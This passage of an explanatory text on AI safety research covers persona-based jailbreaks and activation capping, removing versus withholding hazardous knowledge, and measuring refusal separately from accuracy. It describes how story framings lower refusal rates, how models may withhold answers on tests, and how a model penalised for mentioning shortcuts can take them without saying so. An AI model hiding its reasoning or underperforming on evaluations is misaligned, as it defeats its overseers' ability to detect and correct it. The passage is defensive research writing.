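If a role works by changing which character the model answers as, another defence is to keep the model close to its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The axis is the difference between the models' average activations as the default assistant and in the roles. Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers later in a conversation (0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

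Their remedy, activation capping, changes the model while it runs and involves no retraining. If $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed on it, the activations $h$ become

$$h' = h + v\,\max(0,\ \tau - \langle h, v\rangle)$$

Activations already above $\tau$ stay as they are. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a cut of that size would still leave a success rate of roughly 26–35%. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same tests they report, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

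None of the four ability tests covers fiction, and a model held near its assistant persona might write dull villains. In one example, a capped Qwen still played a corrupt information broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives. That is a good result if the user really wants inside information, but not if they are writing a crime novel.

### Withhold the knowledge or remove it?

The case for withholding hazardous knowledge is that most of it also has legitimate uses. The same facts about viruses can help design a vaccine or a weapon, and a model that still has them can answer a verified researcher and refuse an anonymous user. Developers can also loosen a refusal policy that turns out to be too strict. But a company or government could filter political history out of the training data as easily as virology, and restoring it would then require new training.

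One argument for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, rather than training the model to withhold it, is that people could still extract withheld knowledge by finding a framing that works or retraining the model. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Removal also reduces the need to refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, since the model couldn't answer the dangerous ones correctly anyway.

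O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for models that run on a company's own servers. The developer could filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data and give trusted users a version that can look it up in a restricted database. Filtered models can still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, which is usually a weakness but would make this arrangement possible. It wouldn't work for open-weight models, whose users can supply any documents they can find. It also assumes that looking facts up is as good as having learned them, which seems doubtful for expert work that requires connecting many of them.

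On this evidence, removing knowledge makes most sense for narrow, specialised knowledge in models that others can modify. For broader subjects, and for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, developers have to rely mainly on training models to refuse.

### Measuring refusal and knowledge separately

Let $r$ be the share of hazardous questions that a model refuses and $a$ its accuracy on those it answers. The share that it answers correctly is

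$$(1-r)\,a$$

A model that refuses 95% of questions and gets 80% of the others right answers 4% of all questions correctly, the same share as a model that refuses only 20% but gets just 5% of the others right. The two look equally safe, but if a story lowers the first model's refusal rate to 20% without affecting its accuracy on the questions it answers, it will answer 64% of all questions correctly. The second model can't exceed 5% even if it never refuses, unless the framing also improves its accuracy. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both refusal rate and accuracy under several framings, along with the refusal rate on harmless requests.

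Knowledge scores also have problems. Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing hazardous questions when they came with answer options, so its score in that format doesn't show whether it would refuse an open question. Test-taking tricks can also raise a score. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore also tested their models on a subset that excluded questions other models could answer from the options alone.

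A low knowledge score after safety training doesn't show that the training erased the knowledge, because the model may be withholding answers on the test. Useful checks include training the model on unrelated text to see whether its accuracy returns, and comparing it with a model that never saw the material.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but training can distort that evidence too. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it can learn to take them without mentioning them. Fewer mentions therefore wouldn't show that the model took fewer shortcuts.
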